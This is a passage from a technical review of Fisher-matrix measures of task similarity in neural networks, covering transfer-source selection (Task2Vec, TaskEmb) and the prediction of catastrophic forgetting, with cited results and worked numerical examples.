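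Shuffling the words gave a baseline of 0.025, far below the measured overlap. A stricter baseline, which randomised only the direction of each word's probability change and kept its size, was 0.636. The measured overlap exceeds this by 0.063 (95% confidence interval 0.056 to 0.070), about 9% of the raw overlap. The rest follows from the models assigning similar probabilities to the same words.

The equivalent control for weights multiplies all of task B's derivatives for each weight by one random sign. This leaves task B's diagonal and eigenvalues unchanged but scrambles how its weights combine. In the four-weight example, the full overlap averages 0.375 over the 16 possible sets of signs, while the actual overlap is 0. If the observed overlap of two tasks in a large network is no higher than the overlap after scrambling, there is no evidence that they share anything beyond sensitivity to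 the same individual weights.

Doan and colleagues compare tasks through the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of dot products between the gradients of the network's raw output on different inputs. In very wide networks these gradients barely change during training, which makes the analysis tractable. For each task, they find an orthonormal basis V for the span of its output gradients, then compute the overlap matrix O = V_AᵀV_B for tasks A and B. The singular values of O are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spans, and the largest cosine appears in their bound on forgetting.

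For a squared-error loss, the kernel and Fisher overlaps use the same gradients. Let Σ_A and Σ_B be the diagonal matrices of each task's singular values, which measure how strongly its gradients vary along each direction. The Fisher overlap is the sum of the singular values of Σ_A O Σ_B, divided by √(tr Σ_A² · tr Σ_B²). The largest cosine leaves out Σ_A and Σ_B, so a shared direction that hardly affects either task can raise it to 1. It must reach 1 when the number of independent gradients in task A plus the number in task B exceeds the number of weights in the network.

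For classification, the scores also differ because the Fisher matrix gives little weight to inputs the network is confident about, while the kernel of raw outputs doesn't down-weight them.

The assumption that gradients stay fixed also fails in some of the networks Doan and colleagues trained. The kernel settled after one task on a split CIFAR benchmark but kept changing steadily on the MNIST tasks. Gradients from the same task can therefore look dissimilar when they are taken at different checkpoints.

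### Block approximations

A block approximation keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers. Even one block can be large. The first layer of the network that Ritter and colleagues trained on shuffled MNIST has 784 inputs and 100 units, so its block has 6.1 billion entries. They replace it with two small tables:

F_layer ≈ P ⊗ Q, with P = E[aaᵀ] and Q = E[δδᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of P by every entry of Q. P and Q together have about 625,000 entries. The formula is exact for a single example, but for a whole dataset it assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the derivatives backpropagated to it.

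With the Kronecker form, a layer's overlap is the overlap of the two P tables times the overlap of the two Q tables, so two tasks overlap in a layer only if they share both input and output directions.

The independence assumption can still fail badly. For example, task C might pair input v1 with readout v1 and input v2 with readout v2, while task D pairs input v1 with readout v2 and input v2 with readout v1. Both tasks use the two directions equally on each side, so they have the same P and Q tables, but their gradients are orthogonal.

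| Pair of tasks | Diagonal overlap | Kronecker overlap | Full overlap | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ritter and colleagues replaced the diagonal with the Kronecker form in an EWC-style penalty. They first trained a network with only two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 differently shuffled versions of MNIST in turn. With the Kronecker form, average accuracy stayed above 90%, nearly matching a network trained on all the data at once, while the diagonal did clearly worse. On a sequence of five image datasets, average accuracy was 85.40% with the Kronecker form and 82.71% with the diagonal. Most of the gain came from the last two datasets, including CIFAR-10 (59.11% against 53.80%). The improvement was small on a sequence of two tasks, digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9.

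This pattern suggests that interactions between weights matter most when many tasks compete for a small network. Ritter and colleagues also caution that estimating those interactions may take a lot of data. The 2024 paper *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* applies these approximations to fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained model, and likewise says that the Kronecker form describes the loss more accurately.

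### The size of the cross terms

Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UCLIR*, split the estimated damage to an old task into two sums. With dwᵢ for the change in weight i,

damage ≈ ½ Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ dwᵢ² + ½ Σ over pairs i ≠ m of Fᵢₘ dwᵢ dwₘ

Diagonal EWC penalises only the sum over single weights. It omits the sum over pairs, which Aouaidjia and colleagues call a hidden cost and which can either increase or reduce the damage. In the four-weight example, let c = p(1 − p) and move the weights a distance t along g_A. The single-weight sum is ct²/8 and the pairs add 3ct²/8, so the diagonal predicts a quarter of the damage to task A. If the weights move the same distance along g_B, the single-weight sum is again ct²/8, but the pairs contribute −ct²/8 and cancel it. This second move does no damage to task A, but diagonal EWC penalises both moves equally.

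To address this, they train several small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on different views of an image. No autoencoder's output depends on another's weights, so the cross terms between them are zero in the curvature of the loss and in the true Fisher. They are not necessarily zero in the empirical Fisher, which multiplies gradients computed from the same example and can pick up correlations between the autoencoders' errors.

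Aouaidjia and colleagues do not measure the cross terms. They use the diagonal within each autoencoder and argue that the remaining error shrinks as the autoencoders get smaller. Their experiments compare the design with other continual-learning methods on small image benchmarks, not with a single autoencoder of the same total size, so they don't show that the lack of cross terms caused the good results.

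### When the diagonal is good enough

A low diagonal overlap is enough to show that two tasks have little overlap, because the full overlap can't be higher. The diagonal is also the right measure for changes that treat weights separately, such as rounding each weight or adding independent noise, since the cross terms then average to zero. With only a few hundred examples, researchers can often estimate only the diagonal score reliably.

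Training updates move many weights together, so a high diagonal overlap is weak evidence that training on one task will disturb the other, or that the tasks use the same combination of weights. To test either claim, it is worth computing the full overlap, at least for the few pairs of tasks or layers that matter, alongside the split-half score and the sign-scrambled baseline.

The diagonal of the Fisher matrix is least reliable where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. A layer of ReLU units has natural coordinates, because ReLU applies to each unit separately and rotating the units would change the output. A LoRA adapter has no natural coordinates in the space between its two thin matrices. Rotating that space leaves the model unchanged but can completely change the overlap computed from the diagonal. These rotations don't change the overlap computed from the full matrix, though rescaling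 the space still can.

Two tasks with a low full overlap, or even orthogonal gradients, can still interfere once the weights have moved far enough. With 500 gradients and a million weights, the estimated Fisher matrix is exactly zero along at least 999,500 independent directions. The noise test by Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that changes along such directions are not always harmless.

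## Predicting which tasks transfer to each other

Transfer is the gain on one task from having first trained on another. It can be large when the target task has few labelled examples, and it can be negative. Testing every candidate source task means training a network on each one, so researchers have looked for a score that predicts the best source with little compute. Picking a source with a score built from the Fisher diagonal usually works better than picking at random, and often better than picking the source with the most data. It is much less clear whether these scores work better than a plain embedding of the images or text.

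### Choosing a feature extractor for a new image task

Achille and colleagues tested whether distances between Task2Vec embeddings could pick out a good pretrained feature extractor for a new image-classification task, without training a classifier on each candidate. They built a library of 156 extractors by fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 on particular tasks or groups of related tasks. To measure how well an extractor suited a task, they froze it, trained a linear classifier on its features, and recorded the test error. They trained 4,100 of these classifiers and embedded 1,460 tasks.

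They used two test sets. The first, iNat+CUB, has 25 tasks from iNaturalist and 25 from CUB-200, a smaller collection of bird photographs, and each task is to tell apart the species in one biological order or family. The candidates were the extractors trained on those same 50 tasks, leaving out the one trained on the task in question. The second set, Mixed, combines wildlife and clothing tasks. (The main text gives it 50 tasks and 26 extractors, the appendix 40 and 25.)

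The table shows how much higher the error was than with the best extractor available.

| How the extractor is chosen | iNat+CUB | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | +59.52% | +112.49% |
| Always the plain ImageNet network | +30.18% | +75.73% |
| Symmetric Task2Vec distance | +42.54% | +40.30% |
| Asymmetric Task2Vec distance | +9.97% | +29.23% |
| Model2Vec | +6.81% | +27.81% |

The best extractors had an average error of 31.24% on iNat+CUB and 22.90% on Mixed. A relative excess of 9.97% on iNat+CUB therefore means an error of about 34%, compared with about 50% for a randomly chosen extractor.

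On iNat+CUB, choosing a source task by similarity alone did worse than always using the ImageNet network. Achille and colleagues attribute this to extractors trained on tasks that were very similar to the target but too simple to teach the network much. Most CUB tasks have only a few hundred images. The asymmetric distance corrects for this by favouring complex source tasks. Suppose a small source task lies 0.10 from the target and 0.05 from the trivial embedding, while a large one lies 0.14 from the target and 0.50 from the trivial embedding. The symmetric distance favours the small task. With α = 0.15, the asymmetric distance favours the large task, which scores 0.065 against 0.093 for the small one.

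The symmetric distance beat the ImageNet network on Mixed. This is probably in part because each iNaturalist extractor in that set had more than 10,000 training images, so the library contained fewer weak candidates. Mixed also combines clothes with wildlife, so choosing an extractor from the wrong domain hurts performance badly, but a rough measure of similarity is enough to avoid that mistake.

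The complexity term accounts for most of the gain on iNat+CUB, but it's unclear how much of that gain reflects task complexity rather than dataset size. A task's embedding moves away from the trivial one as its dataset grows, so the correction partly favors extractors trained on more images. The largest iNaturalist task, songbird species, has 64,100 images, and many CUB tasks are also about songbirds. Always choosing the bird extractor trained on the most images might have worked nearly as well for them. The comparison includes neither a dataset-size rule nor the domain embedding that the paper uses as a control elsewhere. Achille and colleagues also seem to have tuned the term's weight of 0.15 on the test sets, though fitting one number to 50 tasks leaves little room for overfitting.

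A further experiment varied the number of training images. At every size, the extractor Task2Vec chose was close to the best and better than the ImageNet network. With few images, fine-tuning the whole ImageNet network took more computation and did worse than training a classifier on a well-chosen frozen extractor. But this experiment had only four target tasks (hawks and their relatives, an order of plants that includes orchids, upper-body clothing, and short sleeves) and five extractors (songbirds, an order of plants that includes daisies, butterflies and moths, upper-body clothing, and clothing colour), and most people could guess the right matches from the names.

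### Model2Vec

Two extractors trained on the same task can differ in quality, and the task embedding can't show that. Model2Vec gives extractor i its own vector:

mᵢ = Fᵢ + bᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the embedding of the task the extractor was trained on (or zero if that task is unknown), and bᵢ is a correction learned from the measured errors of all the extractors on a set of known tasks. For each task, the method standardises the errors and converts them into target probabilities that heavily favour the best extractors. An advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation makes an extractor about seven times as probable. The method then adjusts the corrections until extractors that did well on a task lie close to that task in asymmetric distance. For a new task, it picks the nearest extractor as the predicted best.

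Achille and colleagues evaluated Model2Vec on each task using corrections learned from all the others. It cut the excess error from 9.97% to 6.81% on iNat+CUB, and from 29.23% to 27.81% on Mixed. These gains are modest given that the method needs the error of every extractor on every known task, which the embedding was supposed to avoid measuring. Model2Vec makes most sense for an organisation that maintains a fixed library of extractors and already has those measurements.

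### Source tasks for language models

Vu and colleagues asked the same question about text. They fine-tuned BERT on a source task and then on a target task, and compared the result with a BERT fine-tuned only on the target. They used 33 tasks, eleven each in classification or regression, question answering, and sequence labelling, where the model labels each word, for example with its part of speech. They ran all pairs in three data regimes, over 3,000 combinations. In the "limited" regimes, they cut a task's training set to 1,000 examples and averaged the results of 20 runs.

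Transfer helped most when the target task had little data. The best source task from the same class improved the target score by 5.4% on average when both tasks had full data, and by 47.0% when only the target's data was limited. Some good sources were surprising, such as part-of-speech tagging, which gave large gains on the reading-comprehension dataset DROP when DROP had little data.

To test each predictor, they used it to rank all 32 possible sources for each target, then recorded the position of the source that was actually best. A random ranking would put that source at 16.5 on average. They compared TaskEmb, their Fisher embedding, with three rankings that need less computation, based on dataset size, the slope of the source's training curve, and the similarity of the averaged text representations. The table gives the average position, so lower is better.

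| Target tasks | Data | Dataset size | Text embedding | TaskEmb | Text and TaskEmb combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Full | 8.5 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Question answering | Full | 13.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Sequence labelling | Full | 19.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Classification | Limited | – | 13.2 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| Question answering | Limited | – | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Sequence labelling | Limited | – | 10.1 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

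"Limited" here means 1,000 examples for both source and target, so sources can't be ranked by size. The training-curve baseline, at 14.6 to 17.8 with full data, was about as good as chance.

TaskEmb ranked first among the single methods in every row, but its margin varied a lot. For question answering, the text embedding was almost as good, probably because many of those datasets draw on Wikipedia and domain similarity is a good predictor of transfer. Combining the two embeddings helped only slightly, which Vu and colleagues take as a sign that TaskEmb already encodes some domain information.

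The limited-data sequence-labelling tasks are the best evidence that the Fisher captures more than dataset size and text similarity. Every source had the same number of examples, so size couldn't help predict transfer, and seven of the eleven datasets use text from the Penn Treebank, so the text embedding had little information to tell them apart. Among the ten other labelling tasks, the text embedding ranked the best source 5.0 on average and TaskEmb ranked it 2.5, compared with 5.5 by chance.

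The other measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), scores the whole ranking and weights the top places most heavily. A perfect ranking gets 100%. A high score can be misleading, because any ranking scores well when the sources barely differ. For sequence labelling with full data, ranking sources by size put the best source at an average rank of 19.2, worse than chance, but still got an NDCG of 91.6%.

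### Attempts to repeat the language result

*Fishers for Free?* re-ran part of this experiment on the 22 classification and question-answering datasets, using newly fine-tuned BERT models. With 21 possible sources, the average rank expected by chance is 11.

| Average position of the best source | Fisher | Adam's average | Dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Question answering | 8.0 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

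The Fisher again beat dataset size, but both were closer to chance than in the original study. The paper calls its scores qualitatively similar to the originals, which seems generous. It also warns that the rankings are noisy because many sources produce similar results. The paper's preferred measure, the average of one divided by the position, is also inconclusive. Adam's average scores better when the candidates come from the same class, and the Fisher scores better when they come from both. One reported value can't be right. Dataset size gets 0.136 for classification with an average position of 4.8, but that position implies a score of at least 0.21. The comparison didn't include a text embedding, so it doesn't show how much of the Fisher's advantage comes from domain.

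Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021), in *What to Pre-Train on?*, ran the broadest comparison of predictors, with 42 source tasks and 11 target tasks of at most 1,000 examples each. They trained only adapters, which are small modules added to a frozen network. The choice of source task mattered, because with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with the same architecture, transfer improved performance on the target task in 53% of the source-target combinations and reduced it in 44%.

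Their main measure is regret, the percentage by which the chosen source's score falls short of the best source's. If the best source scores 80 and the chosen one scores 76, the regret is 5%.

| Regret of the top pick | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 12.08% | 14.09% |
| Largest dataset | 15.20% | 15.55% |
| Text embedding | 2.95% | 4.91% |
| Sentence-encoder embedding | 3.08% | 4.50% |
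| TaskEmb | 3.46% | 18.18% |
| Brief fine-tuning on the target | 4.48% | 3.96% |

TaskEmb was competitive on BERT but worse than a random pick on RoBERTa. The transfer results were similar for the two models (the sources' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.94), so the embeddings probably caused the failure. When Poth and colleagues plotted the embeddings, related tasks were close together for BERT but more scattered for RoBERTa.

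A few very bad picks contributed to the RoBERTa figure. The published scores imply that TaskEmb's top choice for CoNLL-2003, which tests finding names in text, was SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on SNLI first cut the CoNLL-2003 score from 85.74 to 32.29. That one pick accounts for about a third of TaskEmb's average regret over the 11 targets. If regret is based on the best of the top three picks, TaskEmb's falls to 5.75%, which is better than the 7.70% for random picks but much worse than the 1.56% for sentence embeddings.

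Another drawback of TaskEmb is that, by Poth and colleagues' estimate, it takes about 30 times as much computation per target as a text embedding, because it requires training on the target first. A rule that takes even less computation than a text embedding did surprisingly well. Ranking sources of the same type as the target (classification, multiple choice, question answering or tagging) first improved the NDCG in 77 of 99 cases.

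### A distance between trained networks

Task2Vec adds asymmetry after comparing the tasks, whereas *Fisher Task Distance and Its Application in Neural Architecture Search* builds it in, by running task b's test data through one network trained on a and another trained on b. If f and g are the empirical Fisher diagonals of the two networks, each scaled to sum to 1, the distance is

d(a → b) = √( ½ Σᵢ (√fᵢ − √gᵢ)² )

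This distance equals the square root of one minus the Fisher overlap of f and g, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an overlap of 0.75.

Most of the paper's evidence concerns how stable the distances between tasks are. It defines four tasks on each of four image datasets, such as recognising a few digits or all ten, and computes the distances with three architectures and ten random starts each. The values depended on the architecture, but the task closest to each target stayed the same. The proof that the distance settles to a fixed value applies only to strongly convex losses, which the paper acknowledges deep networks don't have.

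Only one experiment compares the distance with measured transfer, and the distance's stability doesn't show that it predicts transfer. On ten Taskonomy tasks, including depth, edges and surface orientation, the distances followed a "similar trend" to the results of Taskonomy's brute-force transfer experiments, while the cosine between Fisher matrices disagreed on several tasks. The paper gives plots but no correlation, so the strength of the agreement is hard to judge.

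The method is intended for architecture search, the automated design of networks. It finds the closest known task and searches only the kinds of architecture that worked well for that task. On an 11-class task from the CIFAR-100 image collection, it reached 90.96% accuracy with 3.17 million weights, while the next best method reached 88.92% with 3.66 million. But the paper includes no search that starts from a distant task, so the gain could come from the search method or from restricting the search space at all, rather than from choosing the closest task.

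### Domain, type and difficulty

Sileo and Moens also directly tested what information Fisher embeddings contain about their 101 language tasks by training a simple classifier to predict each task's properties from its embedding.

| Property to predict | Most common answer | Fisher embedding | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of the text | 27.8% | 37.7% | 78.3% |
| Type of task | 20.8% | 35.7% | 50.6% |
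| Number of training examples | 62.4% | 61.3% | 59.3% |

The Fisher embedding contained some information about domain and type, but less than the text embedding did. Neither embedding revealed the amount of training data. The Fisher embedding's low scores may partly reflect the version used, which took the Fisher values of a single 768-number activation vector from separately fine-tuned models. Text embeddings also have an advantage on domain, because the researchers defined the domains by clustering text. The Fisher embedding's lower score on type is harder to explain, because an embedding that represents the task rather than its inputs should capture type.

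In sequence labelling, at least, domain similarity doesn't fully explain how well the Fisher embedding ranks source tasks. For images, most of the gain on iNat+CUB came from difficulty or dataset size, and for question answering a text embedding captures nearly everything the Fisher embedding does.

### Newer predictors

Recent work mostly treats Task2Vec as a starting point. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) still lists it among the standard ways to compare source tasks, but newer methods use other signals.

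Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, tested 130 pairs of tasks on T5. They froze the model and trained only a soft prompt for each task, a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the input. Ranking source tasks by how similar their prompts were to the target's gave an NDCG of 81.85%, against 79.26% for text embeddings. Comparing the prompts vector by vector raised this to 82.5%, which is still less than five points above random ranking (77.89%). Transfer also improved task performance only slightly. The average score was 77.2 without transfer and 77.58 after transfer from a random source, and no method that picked a single source added more than 0.91 points.

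Some 2026 methods drop the probe network. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) selects among vision-language models, which match images to text, and estimates task similarity from written task descriptions and class names alone. It avoids Task2Vec and similar methods because they need images, labels or a probe. Other 2026 methods keep the network but make the comparison directional, as the asymmetric Task2Vec distance did. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) measures how well a source task covers the parts of a particular model that matter most for the target, then predicts how models will rank on the target from their ranks on similar sources.

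*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) measured transfer between all ordered pairs of eight language tasks and reports that the best source is predictable from the directions in which each task's labelled examples push the weights at the shared starting point. The Fisher diagonal discards the signs of these directions. If training on task a takes one small step against its gradient g_a, the loss on task b changes by about −η g_a·g_b, where η is the step size. When two tasks have identical Fisher diagonals, g_a·g_b can still be positive (transfer helps) or negative (transfer hurts). In the one-weight network at w = 0 with x = 1, for example, a task and its copy with every label flipped both have a Fisher value of 0.25, but a training step on either one raises the loss on the other. This explanation fits the toxicity study, in which comparing gradients worked far better than Task2Vec.

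Some of the relationships in that study would be hard to find from the text alone. Two stance-detection tasks, one using English statements about monetary policy and the other using Chinese text, were each other's best source. For three of the classification tasks, the wrong source hurt performance considerably. Text-generation tasks gained from almost any source, so the choice mattered little. The paper also argues that instruction-tuned models, which have already been trained on many tasks, can leave no room for transfer, in which case every selection method scores the same.

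For a language task, it therefore makes sense to check first whether transfer from a few sources helps. If it does, ranking sources of the same type by a text embedding is a strong baseline that needs little compute. A Fisher embedding is worth computing when the candidates share the same text and differ only in their labels. For images, the asymmetric Task2Vec distance remains a reasonable way to choose from a library of extractors, but its choice should have to outperform the extractor trained on the most data from the right domain.

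## Predicting which tasks make a network forget

A network trained on task A and then on task B usually loses some of its skill at A. Researchers can use the Fisher matrix of A to estimate this loss before training on B begins. This estimate can rank tasks differently from the Fisher overlap score.

### The damage from one training step

At task A's optimum, the gradient of A's loss is zero. A small change d to the weights therefore raises A's loss only through the second-order term, which is also where Aouaidjia and colleagues start their analysis:

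rise in A's loss ≈ ½ dᵀF_A d

Let d be one step of gradient descent on a single random example from task B. If g is the gradient of B's loss on that example and h is the step size, then d = −h·g and the rise is (h²/2)·gᵀF_A g. The number gᵀF_A g is the trace of F_A·ggᵀ. Averaging ggᵀ over B's examples gives F_B, the empirical Fisher of B, because the labels come from B's dataset. So

expected rise in A's loss ≈ (h²/2) · tr(F_A F_B)

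The trace also equals the squared dot product between a gradient from A and a gradient from B, averaged over all pairs. It is large when the two tasks' gradients lie along the same line, whether they point in the same or opposite directions.

The formula needs several assumptions:

- The step is small, since the expansion drops third-order terms.
- The network is at A's optimum. Anywhere else, A's loss also changes by about −h·g_A·g_B, where g_A and g_B are the average gradients of the two losses. This term is proportional to h instead of h², so it outweighs the trace when steps are small.
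- F_A matches the curvature of A's loss, which requires the network's probabilities to match A's labels.
- Each step uses one example and plain gradient descent.

The last assumption fails for almost all language models, because developers train them with Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of its recent average squared gradient, which is roughly the square root of B's Fisher value for that weight. Ignoring momentum, every weight then moves by about h per step. The diagonal part of the expected damage becomes (h²/2)·tr(F_A), which is the same for every task B, so only the cross terms between weights depend on B.

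### From one step to a training run

In *Affect and Effect*, a study of continual learning on brain recordings, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) point out that each entry of the empirical Fisher diagonal is the squared average gradient plus the variance of the gradient. They worry that noisy data inflates the variance and makes EWC protect the wrong weights. The two terms also affect forgetting differently, because the average gradient pushes the weights in the same direction at every step while the noise partly cancels out.

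Write m for B's average gradient and C for the covariance of its gradients, so that F_B = C + mmᵀ. If the gradients stayed the same for T steps, the expected rise would be

(h²/2) · [ T · tr(F_A C) + T² · mᵀF_A m ]

With batches of b examples, C shrinks by a factor of b. For T = 1 and b = 1, this reduces to the trace formula.

In the one-weight logistic network, the average gradient soon contributes more to forgetting than the gradient variance does. Suppose w = 2 is the optimum for task A, so F_A = 0.105, and task B gives random labels to the same inputs. Task B's squared average gradient is then 0.145, and its gradient variance is 0.25. With a step size of h = 0.1, one step raises A's loss by about 0.0002. Ten steps raise it by about 0.0089, more than four times the total from applying the trace formula to each step separately, and the average gradient accounts for 85% of that rise.

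For a real training run, mᵀF_A m is therefore probably a better predictor than the trace. It can also be computed without forming F_A, because it is the average over A's inputs of (g_a·m)², where g_a is a gradient on A with a label sampled from the model. This takes one average gradient on B and one gradient per example of A.

### How the trace differs from Fisher overlap

Fisher overlap scales each matrix to a trace of one and adds up the square roots of the products. The trace formula keeps the scale and adds up the products themselves. Take a network with three weights, no cross terms and F_A = (8, 1, 1):

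| Fisher diagonal of task B | Fisher overlap with A | tr(F_A F_B) |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 66 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 80 |
| (2, 1, 7) | 0.76 | 24 |
| (20, 10, 70) | 0.76 | 240 |

The last two tasks have the same overlap, but the predicted damage differs by a factor of ten because B's gradients are larger. The copy of A ranks above the task that is sensitive only to the first weight by overlap, but below it by trace.

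The trace still predicts substantial damage from training on the copy of A, which is misleading for a long run. At A's optimum the copy's average gradient is zero, so only gradient noise moves the weights, and further training on A keeps pulling them back.

### The permuted-digits experiment

Kirkpatrick and colleagues devised Fisher overlap to find out whether EWC gives each task its own weights or lets tasks share them. In their permuted-digits experiment, the overlap stayed high at every depth when they shuffled only a small square of pixels. When they shuffled most of the image, it was low in the early layers and high near the output.

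Besides lacking a chance level, the experiment provides little evidence about forgetting. It measured overlap between tasks that the network had already learned, so the score describes the trained network and could not have predicted forgetting. EWC itself pushes task B away from the weights that task A is sensitive to, which could lower the overlap, and the plot has no curve for a network trained without EWC. The plot also shows overlap against depth, not against the accuracy lost on the first task.

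Later work suggests that the layers near the output contribute most to forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three kinds of image network on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half. They then reset some layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the layers closest to the output recovered much more of the lost accuracy than resetting the same number of early layers. This is consistent with high overlap near the output causing interference there, but Ramasesh and colleagues did not compare the two tasks' Fisher matrices, and their tasks differed in both images and labels.

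### Forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity

Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether more similar tasks cause more forgetting, as they would if forgetting simply increased with overlap, and got contradictory results. A network trained to tell apart two kinds of object forgot less after a second object task than after an animal task. But a network first trained on four classes, two animals and two objects, forgot the object classes more than the animal classes after a new object task.

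Their explanation is that forgetting is worst when tasks have intermediate similarity, and that similarity depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data. A network trained only on objects has not been trained to represent animals differently, so an animal task is somewhat similar to what it has learned. A network trained on both has learned to separate them, so a new object task barely affects its animal classes.

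Two experiments tested this explanation. One added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task to encourage the network to treat unfamiliar images as different, which reduced forgetting. The other blended the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar task in varying proportions, and forgetting was highest at intermediate proportions.

The extra category changes the network that does the forgetting, so a fixed probe network could not detect its effect. Computing both Fisher matrices in the network that has just learned task A therefore makes more sense for predicting forgetting.

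Ramasesh and colleagues also analysed a network whose features are frozen after the first task, so that only the output weights keep training. They proved that its outputs on the first task change by at most the product of the step size, the overlap between the two tasks' features, and the size of the second task's error signal. The network therefore forgets nothing if the tasks share no features. Shared features don't always cause forgetting, however, because training again on identical data has the highest overlap and causes none.

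In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) found a similar peak in a model small enough to solve. A network with two hidden units learns to imitate a random "teacher" network with one hidden unit, and then a second teacher. They vary the similarity between the two teachers' weights from 0 to 1. After the network learns to imitate the first teacher, one of its hidden units has specialised and the other is nearly idle.

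- If the teachers are identical, the network reuses the specialised unit, which already does the job.
- If they are unrelated, it mostly leaves that unit alone and puts the idle one to work.
- In between, it does some of both. It moves the specialised unit towards the second teacher, which damages the first task.

Lee and colleagues scored each unit's importance to a task by how much test error rose when they switched the unit off, then took the dot product of two tasks' scores to measure how much the tasks shared units. This measure rose steadily as the tasks became more similar, while forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity. On blended clothing-image tasks, the dot product generally rose too, and forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity. The scores are not Fisher values, but the results show that a measure of shared importance can keep rising with similarity while forgetting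 rises and then falls.

### Shared features and agreeing rules

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separate the two influences in a theory of very wide networks that use the same output layer for every task. In a simplified version, where the hidden layers stay fixed and only the output weights train, the error on task 1's training data after learning task 2 is

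forgetting = 2 · (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

A network that always answers zero would have an error of 1. Relevant-feature similarity measures how much the two learned rules rely on features that both tasks' inputs share. Rule similarity measures how much the rules agree on those features. If relevant-feature similarity is 0.8 and rule similarity is 0.7, forgetting is 0.2. If rule similarity is instead 0.1, forgetting is 1.4.

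Shan and colleagues define a third quantity, the overlap between the two tasks' input features, which does not depend on the labels. When only the output weights train and the loss is squared error, the gradient of the output with respect to those weights is the feature vector. The feature overlap then equals the subspace overlap of the two tasks' Fisher matrices, if every direction with a non-zero eigenvalue is kept.

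Experiments tested the theory on tasks built from CIFAR-100 images, varying the share of images common to both tasks, the share of common images among those with non-zero labels, and the share of labels that flip between tasks. The formula predicted forgetting accurately, and input-feature overlap had no effect on it. The formula also held for standard benchmarks made by shuffling pixels or splitting up classes.

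This explains why a single overlap number cannot reproduce a peak in the middle. Suppose that making two tasks more similar raises their relevant-feature similarity to s, and that their rules agree on a fraction s of what they share. Rule similarity is then s², and

forgetting = 2s(1 − s)

which is 0 at s = 0, 0.5 at s = ½ and 0 again at s = 1. A score that only rises with s has no peak. One could fit a humped curve that converts overlap into forgetting, but the curve would fail for two pairs of tasks that share the same features to the same extent and differ in how well their rules agree. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), for example, the inputs stayed the same while the second task's targets moved from identical to opposite, and forgetting was largest at the opposite end, not in the middle.

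The term mᵀF_A m can produce a peak because it depends on how training on task B would change the shared weights. It is zero when B is a copy of A, because B's average gradient is then zero, and also when that gradient lies along directions to which A is insensitive.

A network that forgets little may still do badly on the new task. Shan and colleagues study networks with a separate output layer for each task and a strong penalty on weight changes. They find a range of conditions in which such a network remembers the first task perfectly and fits the second task's training data, but fails completely on new examples of the second task. This range is wider when the tasks are dissimilar. A test of whether overlap predicts forgetting should therefore also report how well the network performs on new examples of the second task.

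Forgetting doesn't always peak at intermediate similarity, either. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where agents learned tasks from rewards, forgetting in some settings was highest for the most similar tasks, fell to about half that level for slightly less similar ones, and rose again for very different ones. The pattern also changed with task complexity. These studies define similarity differently, which may explain some of their disagreement.

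### Fisher-weighted updates in language models

Recent language-model studies mostly measure how far an update moves along directions that the old tasks are sensitive to, which is closer to ½ dᵀF_A d than to Fisher overlap. The clearest numbers come from *MixSD* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3 models on invented facts and arithmetic functions and tracked the damage to mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its Fisher alignment ratio is

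R = (dᵀF_A d / |d|²) / (average entry of the Fisher diagonal)

Here d is the total change in the weights, and F_A is the empirical Fisher diagonal of the original model, estimated from 979 examples from the benchmarks that measure the damage. A random direction gives R = 1 on average. The table shows the correlation with forgetting over roughly 40 checkpoints for each model size.

| Model | Alignment ratio R | Squared distance moved |
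|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The direction of the update predicted forgetting better than its size did for all three models. With 40 checkpoints, though, the gap for the smallest model could easily be chance, and checkpoints from the same training run are not independent. Even the correlation of 0.82 leaves a third of the variation unexplained. The formula for the damage multiplies R by the squared distance, so neither R nor distance alone should track forgetting perfectly. Because the ratio is computed from the finished update, it is more useful for explaining forgetting than for forecasting it.

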